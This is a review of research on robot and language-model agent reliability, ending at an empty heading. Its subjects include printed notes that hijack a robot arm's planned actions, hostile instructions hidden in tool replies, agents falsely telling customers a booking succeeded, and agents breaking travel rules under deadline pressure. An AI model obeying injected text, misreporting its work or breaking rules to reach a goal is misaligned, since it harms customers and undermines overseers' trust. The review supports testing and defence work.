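*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of a real workspace where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Each photograph included a printed note. The models planned the arm's next action, but the arm never moved. The 5,670 trials consist of 567 combinations of model, image and command, each repeated ten times, so they provide less independent evidence than 5,670 different combinations would.

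Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed authority succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command. A more explicit command didn't help. Gemini's overall failure rate was 21.3 per cent with the simplest command and 41.2 per cent when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, apparently because there was then a rule for the notes to rewrite.

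In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. It had read both instructions and prioritised the wrong one. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low success rate on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B mainly to inattention and state that it always complied when it mentioned the note, but their own counts contradict this. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2 per cent of failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and complied in only 90 trials. So it obeyed roughly a fifth of the notes it mentioned. The same calculation gives 77 per cent for GPT-4o and 58 per cent for Gemini.

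The team also tried three defences: a warning to ignore text in the scene, a second call to the model to check the plan, and software that covers any text before the model sees the image. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | No defence | Warning | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0 |
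| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the text worked perfectly in this test, but a robot that can't read is of little use in a warehouse or pharmacy. Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about cars, which sometimes have to follow signs held by people directing traffic. Both experiments used older models, so the success rates may not apply to current systems, but the conflict between reading useful signs and ignoring hostile ones remains.

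### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Samarakoon and colleagues used the same 20 notes before and after adding the defences, but a real attacker would change the notes to get around them. If a defence used software to cover text, for example, the attacker would look for writing that the software misses and the model can still read.

If the set of attacks is fixed, developers can build a defence that stops only those attacks. A defence can also appear to work by disrupting the attacker's search. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which shows how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. If a defence makes the gradient useless, an effect called gradient masking, the search fails even though small changes to the input can still cause errors. In an adaptive evaluation, testers therefore study the defence first and then design an attack to defeat it.

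The best precedent for a standard adversarial test comes from image classification. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth only queries the model, so it can often expose gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a later public leaderboard, ranks models using AutoAttack.

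AutoAttack is still widely used. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, call it the de facto standard, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used it to rank 68 defended models. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven models whose altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running, and they suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of that whole family of models.

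AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, though, and researchers have since found stronger ones. Talluri cites one that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Another benchmark in the same review tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model was scored on its worst attack, accuracy was below random guessing. An AutoAttack score is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack may lower.

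Tests for robots and cars also lack a common limit on what the attacker may change. A typical RobustBench test lets each colour value shift by at most 8 on a scale of 255, but no equivalent number covers a poster, a projector and a handwritten note. An agent also makes many decisions rather than a single classification. An adversarial test for agents could still adopt AutoAttack's procedure, which runs several dissimilar attacks with settings that the developer can't adjust. It would also need an adaptive attack whenever a developer claims a new defence.

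### Does robustness to noise predict robustness to attack?

Testing against random corruption takes much less effort than testing against attacks, so it would be useful if results on one predicted results on the other. Ford and colleagues argue that the two are closely linked. They tested classifiers they had trained on noisy images and one that other researchers had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. On average, each kind of training improved resistance to both corruption and attacks, but helped most with the problem it targeted.

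Other experiments had different results. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019), a model trained on common corruptions was no better against attacks than an ordinary one, and adversarial training didn't help with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training could make models much worse at handling corruptions, especially fog and altered contrast.

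Part of the disagreement may come from how strong the attacks were during training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that earlier work used ready-made models without adjusting this strength, and that ordinary adversarial training can perform about as well on corruptions as a more specialised method. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) acknowledges that adversarial training can reduce performance on unfamiliar data, but identifies exceptions when the training attacks are weak. The type of corruption probably matters too. Ford and colleagues' formula applies to Gaussian noise, whereas fog changes the whole picture in a coordinated way.

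Hoak and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 118 image models. Average scores on a set of benchmarks that includes distorted and unfamiliar images explained at most 27 per cent of the variation in accuracy under AutoAttack. The relationship was statistically significant only at the two weaker of three attack strengths, and even the strongest could shift pixel values by no more than 1 on the 255-point scale.

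Frequent errors under Gaussian noise are therefore good evidence that an attacker can find a small harmful change, but good results under noise, fog or blur don't show that an attacker can't. Results also depend on the type of noise. In *When Alignment Fails*, the robot model failed 48 per cent of tasks with Gaussian noise and 85 per cent with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. A patch on the arm made it fail every time, which a tester could not have predicted from either figure.

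## Tool failures in language model agents

A language model agent that books flights or answers customers gets its information about the world mainly from software tools, such as a flight search or a customer database, and not from cameras or satellite signals. A search that times out with an error message is an explicit fault, and one that returns last week's prices without warning is a silent fault.

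### Changing a tool's reply

To use a tool, the agent writes the tool's name and the details of its request in a fixed format. Software around the model then runs the tool and adds the reply to the text that the model reads next. A fault injector wraps this step:

1. It receives each call before the tool does.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault, either at random or according to a plan.
3. If it injects nothing, it runs the tool and passes on the true reply.
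4. If it injects an explicit fault, it returns an error message such as "request timed out".
5. If it injects a silent fault, it returns a reply in the right format with the wrong content, for example a list with one item missing.

Testers don't have to alter the model, so the method also works with commercial models they can only reach over the internet. A matched fault-free run is harder to arrange, because a live flight search may return different prices an hour later. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) deals with this by storing every tool reply from a clean run, then running the agent again with the stored replies and changing just one of them. If the agent reacts by making a call it didn't make before, the tool answers live. The injector connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to software.

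### Random faults in fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. In the τ-bench airline tasks, the agent serves simulated customers and changes bookings in a database. The team used 26 of the 50 tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They also used 165 GAIA questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Most of their reliability measures apply to any language model agent.

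Each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of triggering a fault, and the injector drew its type from this list:

| Fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Server error | 25% |
| Too many requests (rate limit) | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
| Incomplete reply | 5% |
| Malformed reply | 3% |
| Empty reply | 2% |

The four most common fault types make up 90 per cent of the faults, and all four give a visible sign of failure. The score is the fraction of its fault-free performance that an agent retains under faults, capped at 1.

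Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA, but far fewer faults reach the agent than the 20 per cent fault rate suggests. Although the team describes the agent as retrying failed calls, in the published pseudocode the injector itself retries up to three times before returning an error to the agent. These retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5 per cent of triggered faults, or 2.1 per cent of all calls, reach the agent.

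In a task with ten calls, about 19 per cent of runs would contain a fault that the agent could see (1 − 0.979¹⁰). Without the automatic retries, the figure would be 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With retries, even if half of the affected runs failed as a result, the score would still be about 0.9. Incomplete, malformed and empty replies together would reach the agent about once in 480 calls. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the high scores show that an occasional error message rarely causes a task to fail, but they provide almost no evidence about silent faults.

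Fault robustness is one of 12 measures, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions and cost across five runs of each task | Outcomes vary a lot in every model |
| Robustness | Success with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High scores for faults and formats, but large differences between models for rewording |
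| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Recent models judge their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they are no better at telling which tasks they will fail |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures yet have trouble with a reworded request. The retries may explain part of this, because only some runs have a visible fault, while rewording affects them all.

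The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores 1 because its outcome never varies. Low consistency makes fault tests harder to interpret, because a run that fails after an injected fault might have failed without it.

### Repeated runs, altered tasks and faults together

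*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three kinds of stress in one function, R(k, ε, λ). The function gives the probability, averaged over tasks, that an agent succeeds in all of k runs when the instructions are altered to level ε and tools fail at level λ. Gupta calls a plot of the function over many values a reliability surface.

Requiring an agent to succeed on all k runs of a task distinguishes two kinds of agent with the same average success rate. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of success on every run completes a task eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth still scores 90 per cent however often the runs are repeated, and its user can learn which task to avoid.

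At ε = 0.1, the instructions contain synonyms, different date formats or reordered requirements. At ε = 0.2, they also contain irrelevant details, corrections or paraphrases. The agent still has to reach the same end state, such as a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight. At λ = 0.2, the injector gives each tool call a 17.5 per cent chance of a fault. Half of the faults are timeouts and rate limits, and the rest are incomplete replies, changed data formats and out-of-date data. Potentially silent faults therefore make up a much larger share than in the Princeton protocol.

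Gupta compared two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults (81 per cent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 per cent). Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress.

There were too few runs to establish this. If the two designs were equally good, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about one time in eight. On the most heavily altered tasks, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69. The comparison of fault types has the same weakness. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits. According to the introduction, single-run success overestimates reliability by 20 to 40 per cent, but the largest drops in the results are well below that. Both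 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were available in 2024, so the surface is more useful for designing tests than as evidence about current agents.

### What agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared explicit and silent faults directly. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel service and a trading platform. The injector introduced one fault per run, and another language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. The judge had no information about which runs contained a fault, and its verdicts matched a human coder's in 86 per cent of 92 cases.

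There were 1,920 trials, including 384 without a fault. In 226 of the others the fault never activated, usually because the agent never called the affected tool, which left 1,694 for analysis:

| Fault | Trials | Agent noticed a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
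| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The 26.8 per cent false-alarm rate comes from the 306 fault-free trials in which the call under examination had succeeded. If agents raise false alarms equally often when a fault is present, they recognised about 44 per cent of wrong values, (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), rather than 58.8 per cent. The same correction gives 88 per cent for explicit faults.

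Kraishan's measure of recovery can miss harm from wrong values, which seems small in the last column. The measure compares only the final state of the simulated environment, and the injected fault changed only what the agent read. An agent that told a customer the wrong balance, but changed nothing in the environment, would count as recovered.

The 63.3 per cent at the top of that column is the rate at which two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state. Every fault would have looked very damaging without this baseline, but only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery relative to it. Kraishan attributes this to the loss of a capability that no retry can restore, although the injector, as described, causes each fault only once and later calls work normally. The agents may therefore have given up on a tool that would have worked again.

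The experiment also paired three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate. The pairs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, all from 2025 or earlier, and the Qwen pair showed the clearest difference. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models, but the results give buyers a reason not to assume that the reasoning version is more careful.

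### What agents tell the user

Mazumder and Lia looked at the agent's answer as well as its actions. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and ran five agents on them. The types fall into three groups: execution faults, such as timeouts and refused permissions; bad data, which may be out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty; and security faults, which are hostile instructions or false claims hidden in a tool's reply or description.

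| Agent | Execution faults (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Security faults (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic set-up | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 |

On average, the agents passed 92 per cent of the execution scenarios and 47.5 per cent of those with bad data. An agent can pass without completing the task. After a timeout, for instance, it has to acknowledge the error and not invent an answer, so it can pass by stopping and explaining why. The result therefore shows that agents are more honest about errors they can see, but it doesn't measure how often they recover.

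In one scenario, agents had to find the current population of India, and the injector replaced the latest figure with the one from the 2011 census. Although the tool's reply included the year, three agents presented 1.21 billion as the current population. DeepSeek flagged the figure as old, and GPT-4.1 mini gave a figure from 2024.

Mazumder and Lia wrote all the bad-data scenarios themselves but took most of the execution scenarios from an existing benchmark, so part of the gap may reflect how difficult they made the bad-data scenarios. They advise treating the finding as a hypothesis. All the models except DeepSeek V4 Pro date from 2024 and 2025.

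### Finding another route

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and introduced *ToolMaze*, a benchmark that tests whether agents can work around a fault. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task is a chain in which one tool's output becomes another's input, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The easiest tasks have only one route, while others include interchangeable tools or sequences of tools. The benchmark lists every valid route in advance.

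Faults can be explicit or silent, and temporary or permanent. An agent can get past a temporary fault by retrying, but a permanent one forces it to take another route. If no other route exists, it should stop. The injector attaches the fault to whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by happening to choose a different tool. This largely removes the problem Kraishan had, where the fault never activated in more than a quarter of the trials with a missing tool or a renamed parameter.

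Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, with a standard prompt and with one that made them aware of possible tool failures. These are the success rates of two of the models, in per cent:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, failure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
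| Explicit, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 64% of its normal performance after a temporary explicit fault but only 7% after a temporary silent one. Silent faults did far more damage in ToolMaze than in Kraishan's experiment, probably because ToolMaze passes the wrong value to the next tool, so an agent that doesn't question a wrong share price will convert it and email the result.

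ToolMaze is best known for reporting that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model scale than basic task performance. The direction is plausible, but the figure looks more precise than nine models can justify. The developers of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini don't publish their models' sizes, so any such comparison has to rely on the open models or on estimates. Two of the open models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Their success rates without faults were almost identical, at 41.5 and 42.0 per cent, and the larger one did slightly worse with silent faults. A ratio of two rates of improvement is unstable when performance improves this little between a pair of models.

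Zhu and colleagues also state that neither larger models nor prompting solves the problem, but their results show that prompting can reduce it. The failure-aware prompt raised Gemini's success with temporary silent faults from 6.8 to 43.3 per cent, though Gemini still failed more than half of these tasks. When there were no faults, the prompt lowered its success by 2.5 points.

Agents also have to cope with untidy messages from users. Rabanser and colleagues test this by rewording the instructions, as does Gupta. AgentNoiseBench, another 2026 benchmark that Zhu and colleagues cite, injects noise on both the user and tool sides.

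### Do unreliable tools lead agents to break rules?

An agent that can't complete a task properly might take a forbidden shortcut. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that obstacles such as failing tools create pressure to do so even if nobody asks the agent to break a rule.

Only the preliminary experiment injected tool faults. Agents planned trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated environment, while some tool replies had temporary errors, missing parts or small formatting changes. With these faults, the agents met fewer of the trip's requirements. The drop was larger for explicit conditions, such as the budget or room type, than for common-sense ones.

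This is weak evidence that faulty tools make agents less safe. Choosing a hotel that is too expensive is hardly a safety violation, and the experiment doesn't show whether a plan exceeded the budget because the agent chose to ignore the limit or because it never received a correct price.

The main experiments instead created pressure by setting goals that conflicted with the rules. For example, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules prohibited flying and no train would arrive in time. Jiang and Tang measured adherence as the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step, and they counted a goal as a success even if the agent broke a rule to reach it. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success rate also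 fell, from 0.663 to 0.585.

In the Tokyo case, the agent searched for trains, found none that would arrive on time and booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it again found no suitable train but refused to book a flight. A persistent tool outage could similarly block the permitted option, but these experiments don't show how often an agent would then break a rule.

Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations didn't help. Its adherence under pressure was 0.529 with the review and 0.545 without it. Jiang and Tang also tried separating the part of the agent that plans from the urgent messages and failed attempts, which raised adherence under pressure to 0.561 for GPT-4o and 0.558 for Gemini. The gain for Gemini is substantial, but neither model returned to its low-pressure level.

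A direct test would keep the task, the rules and the urgency the same and change only whether the tools fail. Rabanser and colleagues already have most of what this needs. They inject tool faults on τ-bench and use a language model to check the transcripts for wrong refunds, skipped identity checks and unauthorised changes. Comparing violations with and without faults would show whether unreliable tools make customers less safe.

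### Retries, warnings and cross-checks

Retrying is the best-supported remedy for temporary explicit faults. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to Llama, their weakest agent, and its passes after timeouts rose from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its passes after refused permissions rose just as much, but this part of the test is unrealistic because the injected refusal disappears on the second attempt. A real refusal would normally remain until somebody changed the permissions.

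Retries didn't help when tools returned bad data. Llama passed 14 of 40 such scenarios both with and without retries. This is expected, because the software retries only after an error, and in these cases the tool reports success. A retry may also duplicate a booking or payment if the original request went through and only the confirmation was lost.

On their own, agents retry fairly sensibly. In Kraishan's trials, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of faults, depending on the type of fault. They usually changed the request between attempts, and repeated exactly the same request in less than 2 per cent of trials.

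The evidence that prompts help models notice tool errors is mixed. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect on the share of wrong values they noticed, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. In *Tools Fail* (2024), which Kraishan cites, a short disclaimer did help models spot silent errors, but those models only had to judge one result at a time. The ToolMaze results suggest that the effect also depends on the model. The failure-aware prompt helped Gemini and Claude Sonnet greatly with silent faults, but MiniMax-M2.7 gained almost nothing. Warnings may work only for models that can recognise a suspicious value once they look for one.

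Developers can also put the check into software. When tools returned empty results, Llama passed 1 of 10 scenarios without a wrapper, 4 with a wrapper that checked the format of replies, and 7 with all the wrappers combined. The combination didn't help with out-of-date, contradictory or irrelevant data, where Llama passed 12 of 30 scenarios with it and 13 without any remedy. A format check can't detect that a correctly formatted population figure is 15 years old.

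Small differences in these counts mean little. With irrelevant data, Llama passed 1 of 10 scenarios in the main comparison and 3 of 10 in the baseline for the remedies, although the baseline included no remedy.

Mazumder and Lia suggest more specific checks for the remaining faults. Software could check whether a reply is recent enough for the task, look for contradictions between tools, and test whether a reply answers the question. They didn't test these checks, so there is much less evidence for cross-checking than for retries. A second source would also have to be independent of the first. Two travel sites that use the same outdated price list will show the same wrong prices, and a safety monitor that shares the agent's muddy camera will miss the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

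Training may also help. PALADIN (2025) trained agents on examples of tool errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent. Its training covered execution errors, which retries already handle fairly well. To learn to question plausible replies, an agent would need examples in which the tool reports success but returns a wrong value, mixed with enough correct replies that it doesn't learn to distrust every reply.

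## False confirmations and interrupted actions

Many tools change something instead of just returning information. They book a seat, charge a card or send an email. The agent normally learns whether the action worked only from the tool's reply, which can be false or can be lost in a crash.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects false replies into a simulated airline booking system. A customer asks the agent to change a reservation. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still returns a success message, so the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed. The agent could discover this silent fault by looking up the reservation again.

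In one example run, the agent tells the customer that the flight change went through before it looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, receives the old flight details and still tells the customer that the change went through. Both messages are false, but only the second agent ignored evidence it already had.

### Timing the evidence

He and colleagues distinguish these failures by reconstructing the order of events in each run:

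1. The false assertion reaches the agent. Here, it is the success message.
2. Testers define what counts as valid counterevidence. It must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false message, concern the same reservation and the same requested change, and be independent of the injected fault. It must also be enough to contradict the message, using only what the agent can know.
3. They find the step at which this evidence has fully reached the agent.
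4. They find the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, for example in a message to the customer. Correct uses count too, so this step also exists in runs where the fault doesn't fool the agent.
5. They class the evidence as early if it arrived before first use, late if it arrived afterwards, and absent if it never arrived.

They separately record *adoption*, which means that the agent treated the false assertion as true in a message or action.

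Related information isn't always enough to contradict an assertion. In one of the retail tests, the injector changes the option shown for an ordered item. The product page lists the valid options, but the agent can't see that the order conflicts with the page until it identifies which version of the product the customer bought.

The team also had to find at least one permitted series of steps that would reveal the counterevidence before first use, or the case was not admitted. Absent evidence therefore means that the agent could have obtained the counterevidence but never did.

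### One adoption rate, three failures

The experiment covered 1,191 faulted runs across five models and 120 cases, and the fault activated in 1,189 of those runs. A model attempted a case with the fault only after solving it without one. Three of the models repeated their cases, so the main analysis uses only a model's first run of each case.

Of the first runs with a blocked booking change, 141 were usable, and the agent adopted the false assertion in 101 of them (72 per cent). Counterevidence became visible in 44 of those 101 runs, before the agent first used the assertion in 17 and afterwards in 27. No counterevidence became visible in the other 57.

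Converting the published percentages into numbers of runs shows how much the models differed:

| Model | Runs | Early evidence | Late evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All models | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
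| Runs with adoption | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false assertion in every run without early evidence, but in only 30 per cent of runs with early evidence. The overall rate of 72 per cent therefore depends heavily on how often the agents checked.

It also hides differences that matter to developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the assertion every time. V4 Pro never obtained the evidence, so its runs don't show whether the model would have accepted that evidence, while Terra usually obtained it too late. Luna and DeepSeek Flash usually had the evidence in time. Luna adopted the assertion in 1 of 29 such runs, and Flash in 13 or 14 of 25. A reminder to check the reservation might help V4 Pro, but Flash often checked and then disregarded the result.

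By the end of the run, the agent had stopped endorsing the false assertion in 26 of the 27 late cases, but still endorsed it in 14 of the 17 early ones. Correcting the assertion later doesn't undo anything the agent or the customer did in the meantime.

The tool's interface affects these results too. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Runs with early evidence fell from 54 to zero, and runs with adoption rose from 76 to 115. Comparing two models therefore requires giving them identical tool descriptions.

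An agent can miss a problem even when the evidence appears early. In another test, the injector moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

### False success without an injected fault

Agents also falsely report success when nobody is tampering with their tools. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 published customer-service runs from eight model families. In 1,730 of them, the database ended in the wrong state. The agent's last message still claimed success in 616 of these failures, or about 6 per cent of all runs.

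False success made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 per cent in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second check helps, but only telecoms had one, and its tasks also differ in other ways.

Advani identified the false claims mainly by searching for phrases such as "successfully". Human checking confirmed 91.5 per cent of 200 labels. The method may still count some reports as false claims when the agent truthfully said it had made a change but had made the wrong one.

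*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that accurate error messages prevent many false confirmations, because agents usually report a failure honestly if the tool's reply signals it.

### Before, during and after a write

A crash or timeout leaves the agent without confirmation. Whether it should try again depends partly on whether the request is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but charging a card is not.

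A service can make a card charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first and doesn't charge the card again.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when a fault interrupts a write at different points. The experiment used a runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, and a simulated target system with its own record of every change. In the full version, the runtime enters each action in a ledger before sending it and marks it as complete afterwards. These were the main interruptions:

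| When the fault occurs | Has the write taken effect? | Effect of sending a card charge again |
|---|---|---|
| After the ledger entry, before the request is sent | No | One charge |
| After the action is marked as in progress, before it takes effect | No | One charge |
| After the write, when the response is lost or late | Yes | Two charges |
| After the write, before the ledger marks it as complete | Yes | Two charges |

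A runtime with no other information can't distinguish these cases after a restart. It will sometimes charge the customer twice if it always retries, and miss some charges if it never does.

### Preventing duplicates and recovering

The full runtime combines several safeguards. It rejects actions without valid authorisation, keeps the ledger on disk and uses a stable key that the target recognises. After a crash it performs *reconciliation*, which means that it asks the target what happened and updates the ledger. It also requires a tamper-evident record before it marks an action as complete. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that lacked one of these parts:

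| Outcome | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated write after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Repeated write after a lost or late response | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler version |
| Reported as complete, but never happened | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 without the ledger |
| Happened, but never recorded as finished | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
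| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Outcome unknown after a write and a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The last row explains the paper's title. Without reconciliation, the runtime still produced no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the interrupted write had taken effect, so a customer who asked whether a payment had gone through would get no answer.

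Some of the protection came from the operations themselves. The simpler versions never duplicated a change of case status, because the target accepted the change only if the case was still in its previous state. A second request therefore failed harmlessly.

The safeguards cut throughput to about a seventh of the simplest version's, from 319 to 42 operations a second on a Linux machine and from 20.6 to 3.0 on a Windows machine with an external USB drive. If operations run one at a time, each takes about 24 milliseconds on the Linux machine instead of 3. That difference would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for its language model, but it could matter to a service that runs thousands of agents.

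A more serious drawback appeared when the runtime could not save its evidence properly. In 75 of 100 such trials, it left the action unresolved because it does not mark an action as complete without that evidence. Developers have to decide whether stopping is better than continuing without evidence.

These results test the runtime and not the model's judgement, because Xu collected 96 model responses beforehand and replayed them in every version, so no model decided what to do after a fault. The responses contained only 42 distinct proposals, so the 7,513 trials on each machine provide much less evidence than 7,513 independent trials would. Many of the results also follow from the design, since a runtime without a ledger can't record an action as finished. The work is a single-author preprint without peer review, and its data are not public.

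### What live models do after a timeout

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested the models' decisions. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with six simulated services and had instructions to perform every action exactly once. These are the duplicate rates for the six strongest:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
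| It took effect, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strong models handled lost replies well because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models checked less reliably and produced duplicates in 18 per cent of these runs.

The same check fails if the request is still in progress. Suppose a payment request times out. The agent looks at the account ten seconds later, finds no charge and sends the request again. After 90 seconds the original request takes effect too, and the customer has paid twice.

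Li proves that no agent can solve this by checking alone. A lost request and a slow one look identical until the slow one takes effect. To always complete the task after a lost request, an agent must eventually resend it, but if the original was only slow, it can still arrive after the resend.

Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. When every delay was 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed the action exactly once in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour did so in only 84 per cent of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Under the same delays, software that used idempotency keys on every write did so in 92 per cent of runs, in under a minute.

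Across all the faults tested, offering keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The agents usually attached a key without prompting. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt, so the service treated the two as separate requests.

The 74 per cent in the table is a poor measure of the agents' judgement. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to act. The rate was almost the same for nearly every model, and it mainly reflects how many of the test's writes did not accept an idempotency key.

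Some apparent safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries are the best-supported remedy for temporary errors when a tool only reads data, but in these tests they cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72 to 50 per cent. Agents also duplicated more non-idempotent writes when they could look them up afterwards (28 to 31 per cent) than when they could not (13 per cent). When they could not look up a write, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the answer.

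GPT-6 Sol showed a similar effect when told that the software around it would check before every retry. With slow requests, it asked the operator in 3 per cent of runs instead of 12, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The software's check could not detect requests in progress either.

### Recording what really happened

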